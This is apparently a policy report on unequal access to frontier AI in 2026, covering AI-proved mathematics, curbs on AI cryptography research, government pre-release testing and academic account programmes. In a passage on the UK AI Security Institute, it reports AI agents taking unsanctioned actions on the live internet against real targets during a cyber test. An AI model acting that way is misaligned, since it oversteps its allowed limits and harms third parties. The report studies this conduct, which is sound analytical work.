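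Both teams relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba of a research institute in Madrid and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University. Spain's lack of a frontier developer is not enough to explain why the discovery was made in America, because mathematicians at Princeton did not have OpenAI's model either. Buckmaster had a collaborator at a developer, which most American academics do not. Such collaborators are easier to find in New York or California than in Madrid, but one partnership is weak evidence of a national advantage.

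### What mathematicians have asked for

Some mathematicians were worried about depending on these companies well before September. On 2 June a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by the end of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

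The group holds that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. It warns that departments and funders may start rewarding the use of AI for its own sake. That would disadvantage people who lack access to the technology or do not want to depend on companies whose values they reject. The group also expects universities short of money to accept unequal terms when they work with technology companies.

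The declaration's remedies include public computing infrastructure and research laboratories independent of industry. It also asks mathematicians to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would be good enough and, if not, whether their values are worth a delay in results. Those who take this advice would voluntarily accept an access lag. The declaration is a statement of principles, so it neither compares countries nor counts people who lost a job or a grant for lack of a model.

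In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved more than 100 other open problems, again before outsiders could use the model. OpenAI gave no details at first, so mathematicians who knew that solutions existed but could not read them had to choose between waiting and working on problems that might already be solved.

By then nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI responded by approaching some of them about an advisory group, which became the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026), one of its nine members, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members take no money from AI companies and have signed nothing that limits what they say, apart from ordinary confidentiality. Hairer criticises companies for releasing important results on their own websites with "abject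 levels of scholarship", and admits that the companies are free to ignore the group's advice.

The group asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which followed on 29 September, starts with the question of access. The group does not endorse testing advanced problems on models that the wider scientific community cannot use, and it asks companies to stop. The rest of its advice on releasing results is for companies that continue anyway. For each result, they should:

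- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- deposit the proof in an archive that no AI company controls
- cite earlier papers that introduced the same ideas
- supply a computer-checkable version where possible
- help pay for the work of understanding proofs that no human yet understands

A company that releases many results at once should say how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Without this information, readers cannot distinguish a model that solved 100 problems out of 120 from a much weaker one that solved 100 out of 10,000.

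According to the group, a clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people angry with OpenAI may have been more likely to respond.

Full disclosure would still leave outsiders at a disadvantage, because they could check a proof but not run the model on their own problems. Free academic accounts don't help, because they give access only to released models. If companies stopped testing advanced problems on internal models, outsiders would have a fairer chance of proving theorems first, but everyone would wait longer for the results, which would harm a country that mainly wants to use new mathematics.

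OpenAI says it published the Navier–Stokes proof to show people how fast AI is improving and what future models might be able to do. It does not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI was still training the model and trying to understand it. That reasonably justifies not selling the model yet, but it is a weaker justification for using it to compete with mathematicians. Unsolved problems do make good tests, though, because no model can have seen the answers during training.

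### Could AI open up mathematics?

An anonymous mathematician in the United States makes a more hopeful case in *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). A doctoral student in a well-funded group can ask a colleague to explain a technique or suggest a problem, while a student working on an unfashionable subject may have few people to ask. A chatbot can give the isolated student some of that help by filling in background, working through examples and answering elementary questions without making the student feel foolish.

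Released models are already good enough for much of this. A doctoral student in Kampala needs a patient explanation far more often than a solution to a Millennium problem, so an ordinary account may do more for her than access to an internal model. The essay contains no data, but its argument is consistent with the experiment with AI comments on preprints, in which early-career authors and those from non-English-speaking countries responded most. The essay also notes that the benefit could disappear if better-funded groups use more powerful systems to extend their lead, or if departments expect more papers from everyone.

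Departments could also reduce what mathematicians lose when someone else proves a result first. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession stop placing most value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI can produce the argument with little work, and give more credit for explaining and simplifying proofs. If hiring committees did this, a mathematician in Warsaw would lose much less when an internal model produced a proof first. The report also recommends lasting partnerships with industry, which would help the universities that get them but could widen the gap between them and other universities.

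The Leiden Declaration warns that the threats from AI often affect students and early-career mathematicians disproportionately. Harvard CMSA wants universities and funders to give priority to training and supporting them.

Neither document measures how much unequal access contributes to the problem. Wider access would help a student who fears for her career because companies have models she can't use, but it would worsen the position of a student who fears that every other applicant now has a good model.

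### How the restrictions on cryptography began

Cryptographers design ways to keep messages secret and try to break each other's designs to find out which are safe. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody has found a way to solve in a reasonable time. A powerful quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics.

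On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of those replacements. An internal research version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes how a quantum computer could attack two of the new standards, but the attack would take more than 2^1000 operations, so nobody could carry it out (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The other three support the security of such systems. An outside panel of cryptographers saw the results before publication and put out an assessment, so outsiders could examine this work even though they could not use the model.

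On 2 December the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption because of discoveries by AI companies. It described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint notice, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

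In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

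*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between the companies and the government had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. In a Reuters report of 6 December, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They also described three proposals: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on customers' ability to look for weaknesses, and giving the NSA the first look at any significant finding.

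| Date in 2026 | Event | Who lost access to what |
|---|---|---|
| October | Anthropic reportedly pauses AI research on cryptography | Its own researchers lose the use of its models for this work |
| November | Google reportedly does the same | Its own researchers lose the use of its models for this work |
| 2 December | The NSA cites AI companies' discoveries and urges a change of encryption | Nobody |
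| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the weaknesses but withhold the details | Outsiders cannot study the findings |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the three proposals | Nobody yet |
| 8 December | Anthropic bars customers from developing ways to break widely used encryption | All customers lose Claude for this work |

The pauses are less certain than the discoveries. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company agreed to one. On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but protecting the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This broad denial would be compatible with the NSA having asked for a pause in one field. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, lists earlier reports of pauses in The Information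 and The New York Times, although the different reports may share sources.

### What Anthropic's customers can no longer do

According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*, customers may not use Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used encryption or to solve the mathematical problems that encryption depends on. The ban took effect on 8 December for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers can still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code.

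Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes some safeguards for security professionals, and even independent researchers can apply for its Defense Access tier. The new limits still apply to everyone in the programme, so cryptographers in Michigan and São Paulo lost the same access on the same day.

Anthropic expects the limits to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models (about one in 17,000). This figure is a poor measure of the effect on cryptographers, because there are so few of them. If they accounted for one session in 10,000, the company could block 60% of their sessions and still affect only 0.006% of the total. Anthropic also concedes that it may block permitted work by mistake, including some research in number theory and computational complexity. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports hearing from colleagues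 whose ordinary academic questions are now refused by models that would have helped a few weeks earlier. Grubbs does not say how many colleagues reported this.

The limits also cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements, which the NSA wants everyone to adopt. Cryptographers learn whether such systems are safe by trying to break them. The panel that reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers expects researchers to make the theoretical attack more efficient, but does not know whether it could ever become practical. Cryptographers outside the company will now have to investigate whether it could without using Claude.

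### What a clearance rule would do to foreign researchers

A US security clearance normally requires US citizenship. A government agency or a contractor with classified work must sponsor the applicant. A few foreigners with rare skills get a limited authorisation instead.

A clearance rule would therefore exclude more people than the export controls of June 2026, which did not apply to permanent residents. A German with a green card could work for an AI developer but not on its sensitive cryptography. Tomás, the Brazilian visiting researcher, could not work on the cryptography either if a developer hired him. Mira, a US citizen, could do so once her employer had arranged her clearance.

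The effect on academics depends on details that are still unknown, including how widely the NSA intends to apply its rules. The reported proposal covers people in the AI industry. If it went no further, it would not affect academics in the United States or abroad, since neither group can use the companies' internal models.

If the government also required a clearance to search for weaknesses with a released model, the two groups would fare very differently. Most American academics would at first be unable to use a model this way, but some could find a sponsor. Ayesha, the Pakistani doctoral student in Ohio, could not get a clearance however good her work was, and her supervisor might have to give the project to an American student. Hardly anyone in Oslo could qualify.

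Clearances could also affect researchers who never wanted to use the model. People who hold clearances generally have to let the government review their writing on related subjects before they publish it. American papers might then come out years late or not at all, so researchers in other countries could learn less from them.

### The security case and the objections

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Fable in June, because the companies say the weaknesses are real. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about the problem longer than almost anyone, don't expect to finish replacing their encryption until the first half of 2027. If they published the details now, or let customers rediscover them with Claude, attackers could use the method against hospitals and banks that have barely started replacing theirs.

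VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that the government should decide "who sees what when". On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography and that adversaries will make similar discoveries whatever legitimate researchers do. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article to defend their own testing. Three days later, Anthropic stopped its customers from doing the same kind of testing with Claude.

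Goldwasser is probably right that secrecy can't last, but a delay may still be useful. Open-weight models trail other released models by roughly four to ten months, so one could match the current Claude at this work during 2027. The delay would give the companies time to replace their own encryption, but slower organisations might not have enough time. This is a reason to temporarily restrict attacks on the old systems, but a much weaker reason to ban testing of the new ones, which people will depend on for decades.

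In EconoTimes' *Nadim Kobeissi Flags Access Gap in Advanced AI Research* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi says that researchers without the tools behind recent results may find it harder to verify them. His examples are the lattice papers and a proof, completed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Neither is a very good example, because computers have checked the proofs and anyone can run the check again. Outsiders do lose the chance to see how the model reached a result or to extend the method. Kobeissi's concern applies much better to the weaknesses that the companies confirmed three days after the article appeared, because outsiders have no named algorithm or published method to check.

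Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. The engineers who must now replace vulnerable systems would lose a tool for understanding the weaknesses and designing alternatives. Grubbs suspects that large companies such as Google would negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers went without. Grubbs also argues that the NSA has sought at various times to control academic cryptography and could now succeed in the name of AI safety. The US government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s.

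Grubbs also expects the United States to suffer. Some American cryptographers would move to Europe, others would do nearly secret work for AI companies, and talented foreign students would study elsewhere. This could happen if Washington restricted the research itself or barred foreigners from it. Anthropic's present limits would not have that effect, because they apply to customers everywhere. A cryptographer who moved from Michigan to Paris still could not use Claude for this work.

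### Which countries lose more

So far, these restrictions have mostly separated developers from everyone else. American academics could not use OpenAI's internal model in September, and in December they lost the same uses of Claude as foreign academics did. The pauses in cryptography kept even the developers' own researchers from using their models on the subject.

China may lose the least from American limits on cryptography, because its developers do not answer to the NSA and its cryptographers can use domestic models. If those models find the same weaknesses, the limits will have delayed researchers in Brazil and Norway more than those in China, as Commey's comparison of waiting times would predict.

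Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they mention no other government. Such early notice gives the United States an advantage that does not depend on using a model. A first-look rule would make this arrangement permanent and give the NSA time to protect American systems, or to read foreign messages, before other countries knew of a flaw. Unless Washington told them privately, other governments had little to help them decide which systems to replace first. One of the few clues was a New York Times report of 7 December, which Grubbs recounts, that elliptic-curve cryptography was an area of concern.

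## How governments seek early access and respond to losing it

The encryption warnings of December left most governments dependent on what the US government chose to tell them. An agency that can test a model before its release has a better chance of finding such dangers itself. The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which reached agreements in May 2026 to evaluate several developers' models before they are released to the public, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Other governments have to ask American companies for early access, and during 2026 the White House began to influence the companies' answers.

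### Britain's dispute with Washington

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It cannot force developers to cooperate, but the leading ones have let it test their models. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models together and share access to them, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the British institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

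In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week.

A likely reason, reported by Politico on 24 September, is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official who said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official claimed that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet the British institute had helped to test Fable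 5's safeguards before its launch in June and had tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release. Those tests fit the policy only if American officials had finished their own tests first each time.

The White House's request was not an order, but Anthropic had good reason to comply because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models three months earlier.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. The Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives. He said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's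 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

It is harder to tell what the institute then received. On 1 December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, a version that ordinary customers cannot get. That is evidence of fuller access, but not necessarily earlier access. The institute's blog posts up to late October discuss Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 but include no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, though the institute does not publish everything it tests.

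Mythos 5.1 also matters for scientists, because Anthropic first offered it only to "a set of US organisations". Jones reports that approved users came through two programmes, one for cybersecurity professionals and one for life scientists. Anthropic had developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had just enrolled its first participants. A biologist at an enrolled laboratory in Boston could therefore use a model that no laboratory in Cambridge, England, could get, however well qualified its staff. This restriction separated American research organisations from foreign ones, whereas the June suspension had taken Fable from everyone. It probably affected few people at first, and biologists abroad could still use Anthropic's Opus models.

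### What a testing agency loses by waiting

If a government waits for the developer's own test results, its staff will not learn how to test the model themselves. A model's score depends partly on the tools, instructions and computing power the testers give it. The institute found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable models appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. Someone who has never run a model will struggle to tell whether it failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the testers stopped too soon.

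Testers also see behaviour that nobody planned to measure. On 28 July the institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge involving GitHub and ran it 122 times. In ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The institute had to work out what had gone wrong, which it could not have done from a published score.

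Models can also improve noticeably in five weeks. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows by about 18% in five weeks and 56% in three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

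Defenders also have little time to prepare. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* argues that they have only until an open-weight model matches the closed ones, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. The institute put the lag between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. At least five weeks, or 16% to 29% of that time, passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Britain's announcement.

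One delay of this length would not ruin the institute, which had plenty of other models to study. Repeated delays could do more harm, because good testers might leave for places with newer models and foreign agencies would have less reason to cooperate with those who stayed. As recently as July, CAISI and the institute had jointly assessed China's Kimi K3.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Mythos caused alarm in Europe in April, and Germany's central bank warned that European governments needed to request access to protect their banks. Several American banks were already arranging access, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*.

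OpenAI made the first offer in May, when it announced that European partners could have GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model for vetted cybersecurity defenders. The European Commission welcomed this and said that its talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Anthropic had skipped a European Parliament hearing on Mythos's risks the week before. Tech Brew suspects that OpenAI was trying to outdo Anthropic as much as to help Europe.

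ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a wait of five months from the start of negotiations, while Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports three months from Anthropic's promise of access in June. Anthropic and the US government had both restricted the model (Tweakers, *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*), so neither was solely to blame for the delay.

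By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version. ENISA had a better experience with OpenAI and was testing GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release.

| Model | Released in 2026, at least to some users | Britain's AI Security Institute | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Tested in April | Apparently no government or company had it by mid-May |
| Mythos 5 | June | In use by July | ENISA got access in September |
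| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested in the week of release | ENISA testing it by 11 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Not tested before release | Still closed to ENISA on 10 September |

The EU has legal leverage that Britain lacks. Since August the AI Act has let the Commission demand access to the riskiest general-purpose models and fine developers that refuse, by up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million. ENISA got Mythos 5 a month later, but Anthropic had promised access in June, so the new powers may have made no difference. They would also be hard to use if the US government forbade a developer to comply, because the developer would then have to break US or EU rules or stop selling the model in Europe.

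### India and South Korea after June

The cut-off of Fable and Mythos in June led to calls in India for faster work on "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under national control. *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion article from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, argues that policies in several countries reflect the same need for national control. India is building shared computing capacity and supporting Indian-made models. South Korea is paying for national models and expanding its supply of advanced chips.

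These policies build on plans that India and South Korea had before the cut-off. India approved its national AI programme in 2024, and South Korea chose companies to build national models in 2025. The cut-off gave both governments a stronger argument for those plans.

Neither country could have replaced Fable with a model of its own in June. India had no model in Microsoft's top 200, and South Korea's best was further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models, which scientists in both countries could download. So South Korea's national models do not obviously give its scientists a more capable fallback than open-weight models do. They may still be worth having, because a Korean developer can focus on the Korean language and the government can be sure of getting new versions.

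TRT World accepts that a national model alone does not make a country independent. A country without chips, electricity and engineers cannot keep the model up to date or run it for many users.

### China's open models and their users abroad

Chinese scientists lacked legal access to leading American models long before June, although many used ChatGPT anyway. They also have strong domestic alternatives. The joint British and American assessment in July found that one of them, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks, but a scientist who wants help with statistics or code may hardly notice the difference.

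In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI by distillation. If the accusation is right, some Chinese developers depend on American models more than their own releases suggest, and tighter American limits on access could slow them down.

Those developers win users abroad partly because their models are cheap. The AI Security Institute compared the cost of cyber tasks that an American model and a similarly capable Chinese one could both complete every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, and the last comparison may overstate DeepSeek's advantage, because its model did worse than older American models on long, multi-step attacks.

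Open weights also became a much better selling point in June, because no government can withdraw a downloaded copy. Releasing them helps China diplomatically, whether or not Beijing planned it. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish weights, because it attracts users who might not trust or pay for a Chinese service. But users can easily switch to another model, as the Ugandan developer of Sunflower did when it moved from Qwen to Google's Gemma.

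China could also restrict foreign access. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, which it promised for the end of July. The first foreign users therefore depended on a company's servers, as Claude's users do. The Chinese government has legal means to stop releases. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to its list of technologies that need an export licence. If it added the weights of advanced models, foreigners could keep the copies they had but might never get newer ones.

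American politicians also worry about dependence on Chinese models at home. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and said removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead. An American laboratory doing research under a federal contract could then lose access to models that its foreign competitors can still use.

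### Does restriction protect security and a national lead?

Supporters of restricting access have good evidence that the newest models are dangerous. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security and planted no deliberate way in (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*). With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

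A government that expects such abilities to spread will reasonably want to fix its own systems first. Every organisation that holds a model without safeguards also adds some risk of theft or accident. In the institute's July test, for example, agents attacked real targets.

But that is a weak case for withholding models from British testers. American hospitals and banks use much of the same software as British ones, so a flaw that testers find in London can be fixed in both countries. The testers may also find faults in the model that its developer and CAISI missed. And if the American review takes several weeks, British defenders lose some of the few months they have before an open model matches the new one.

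US officials told developers they planned to review only closed models, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. This is understandable, because they can do little about weights that are already public. However, the more capable open models become, the less security Washington gains by making its allies wait for closed ones.

Restricting access to keep a national lead is a different aim, because it makes an ally's progress a disadvantage. Leicht expects the two aims to become hard to separate. An intelligence agency that knows of secret flaws in foreign software might want to find out which ones a new model can detect, and exploit them before anyone else gets the model. Politicians might also want American companies to have first claim on scarce AI services, much as a recent proposal would have given them first claim on American chips.

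Nothing so far suggests that restrictions have given American science much of a lead. In the earlier worked example, a two-month delay in access to restricted models produced only a small lead, and the US government would have to repeat the delay with every new model to keep it.

### Does restriction drive allies to rivals?

Critics of access restrictions warn that countries that cannot rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones. DeepSeek's large market share in Belarus and Russia is consistent with this, but neither country was an American ally before the restrictions.

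In 2026, Britain lobbied Washington until it got its access back. The EU negotiated with Anthropic for months and welcomed an offer from OpenAI, so the first rival to benefit from its frustration was another American company. Britain also signed agreements on AI testing or safety with Australia in May and Germany in June, which could make all three countries a little less dependent on Washington.

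Competition between American AI companies may do less to protect allies' access in future. In May the EU could turn to OpenAI when talks with Anthropic went slowly, but the White House has since reportedly taken control of both companies' lists of early users. If it refused an ally, both companies might have to refuse too.

The House chairs' examples also count against this argument. American companies had full access to the public models of Anthropic and OpenAI and still chose Chinese ones, mainly because of price and ease of use. Foreign universities have the same reasons to choose them, so a rise in their use abroad would not prove that American restrictions caused it. To separate the effect of the restrictions from that of price and ease of use, researchers could check whether use of Chinese models jumped after 12 June in laboratories that had relied on Fable, and whether it stayed high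 after Fable returned.

The argument may prove right over a longer period. Governments and universities need years to change suppliers, so 18 days without Fable was too short for them to do it. A year-long ban would be a much better test, because a laboratory that had rebuilt its software around an open Chinese model might not switch back.

### Should middle powers bargain or build?

Leicht doubts that countries can count on access because they are good customers. Selling another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but every additional user of a frontier model takes up computing power that the developer could sell to someone else. Leicht therefore wants American allies to offer cheap energy and good conditions for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If Washington then tried to cut them off, American technology companies that had invested there would have a reason to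 object.

An article from Australia's Lowy Institute makes a similar case for using the country's minerals and renewable energy as leverage. It recommends that Australia work with like-minded countries, since each has limited influence alone, and push for a global treaty that shares the gains from AI. Joint action would make it harder for Washington to play them off against each other. But a threat to withhold minerals could provoke retaliation, and an American company can look for electricity elsewhere.

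Events in 2026 partly support bargaining as a way to get access. Britain had experienced testers, whose work is useful to American officials and developers, and it regained early access within weeks. The EU had a huge market and a new law, but took five months to get a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Britain was recovering access it had before, while the EU was asking for something new, so the comparison does not prove that expertise is a better bargaining tool than market size. It suggests, however, that a country should build testing skills early, because they are much harder to acquire after it loses access.

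A poor country without testers, a large market or spare electricity has little to offer in exchange for early access, and a national model would cost far more than it could afford. Such a country would probably do better to help its universities run open-weight models.

Richer countries can bargain for access and also build their own models. Leicht thinks they cannot match the frontier today but should keep some ability to build, in case they lose access. A government with a usable model of its own can also refuse a bad deal more easily. South Korea is in a better position to do this than Australia, which has minerals but no comparable AI developer.

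In 2026, Britain and the EU won access for a testing institute and a cybersecurity agency. These deals may make both places safer, but they do not give scientists there a better model to work with. The American life-sciences programme for Mythos 5.1 came much closer to doing so. If governments want their scientists to benefit, they will have to ask for places in such programmes as well as early copies for their security agencies.

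## Ways to widen access and the record of each

### Free accounts for academics

Many scientists could lawfully use a frontier model but can't afford one, and AI companies have started giving some of them free accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI promised accounts to 100,000 researchers through 2027, as part of more than $250 million for outside research, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Each successful applicant got a year of access roughly equal to the $200-a-month Pro plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), and could invite four colleagues. The plan included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

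According to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), applicants to OpenAI's programme needed a recent preprint and a job at a recognised university with a high level of research activity. Students could join only if a recipient invited them. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for researchers in Australia*, names nine eligible Australian universities. Journal programmes for poorer countries use nearly the opposite approach. WIPO, for example, gives institutions in Kenya free access because of their location, and charges those in a second group of countries $1,500 a year. OpenAI's rule suits a company that wants impressive results, but it leaves out many of the universities with the least money.

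By 10 August more than 13,000 researchers had applied for up to 65,000 seats, so OpenAI decided to draw lots for the first 10,000. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, in November it doubled its target to 200,000 people and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each new grant gives three people the cheaper Plus plan for up to a year. At list prices of $200 a month for Pro and $20 for Plus, 10,000 Pro seats are worth $24 million a year and 150,000 Plus seats $36 million, so OpenAI can reach 15 times as many people for 50% more.

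OpenAI says most people in the pilot would have stayed within the Plus limits. The heaviest users might still have exceeded them. In July, OpenAI found that nearly 7% of requests from researchers in the top fifth of their field for AI use were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for their peers. If better models help mainly with hard tasks, the cheaper plan may be least adequate for the researchers who would gain most from those models.

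Under the current rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, faculty and postdocs can apply if they have published in the past three years in one of seven areas, which include biology, engineering and mathematics but not economics. They must also work in a supported country. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists many poor countries, including Afghanistan, Angola and Bangladesh.

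Anthropic opened 10,000 seats to scientists worldwide in August (Anthropic, *Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Standard seats are free for a year, and those with five times the usage cost $15 a month. Any academic or nonprofit research institution can apply, even for a single seat (Anthropic, *Claude Team plan for scientists*). *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (Anthropic, 2026) names 20 partners in the company's programme of usage credits.

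People who don't qualify may gain more from a cheaper subscription. TechCabal's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT’s cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa* (2025) reports a price of ₦7,000 ($4.71) a month for ChatGPT Go, which included GPT-5, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Under the United Nations target of 2% of income, Go is affordable where average income exceeds about $2,800 a year, while Plus requires an average income of $12,000.

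Free accounts add little security risk, because the recipients could have bought the same models with the same safeguards. Dependence is a bigger drawback, because after a year a laboratory must pay, reapply or do without. The programme could also help OpenAI sell more to universities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

There is little evidence of results. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* covers more than 1,800 scientists, 98% of whom expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). The speed formula gives that result if AI makes 60% of the work five times faster. But the participants were volunteers guessing about their own work, there was no comparison group, and the company that ran the study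 sells the product.

OpenAI could probably get much better evidence from its August lottery. It planned to choose among eligible applicants at random, so comparing the later papers of winners and losers would show the effect of the accounts. Some losers will have bought accounts or got in later, which would shrink the measured effect, but the comparison would still be far more reliable than asking people to guess. The November round can't provide such a test, because people who rush to apply probably differ from those who don't.

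### Agreements that put one country's scientists first

A government can also negotiate early access for its scientists. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to several of its AI tools for science, including AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses. In the United States, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission works with AI companies to bring their models to national laboratories. OpenAI says its part in the mission also extends to universities.

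Such an agreement needn't cost a government much money if it can offer something else the company wants, such as scientific data or laboratories for testing new tools. It can also cover models that free accounts don't include, as the American life-sciences programme for Mythos 5.1 did.

An agreement that gives one country earlier access can put another at a disadvantage. Suppose Britain and Norway both get restricted models two months after the United States. If AI speeds up 60% of research, each is about 3% behind the United States, by the earlier worked example. A priority agreement then gives Britain access at the same time as the United States. Norway does as much research as before, but it now trails Britain too and will lose more races to British teams. If the developer is short of computing power, serving Britain first could also make Norway wait longer.

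One way to limit this harm is to let approved scientists bring in colleagues from elsewhere. OpenAI's new academic grants already let recipients give a seat to a collaborator at another academic institution. A priority agreement could reserve some places for such collaborators.

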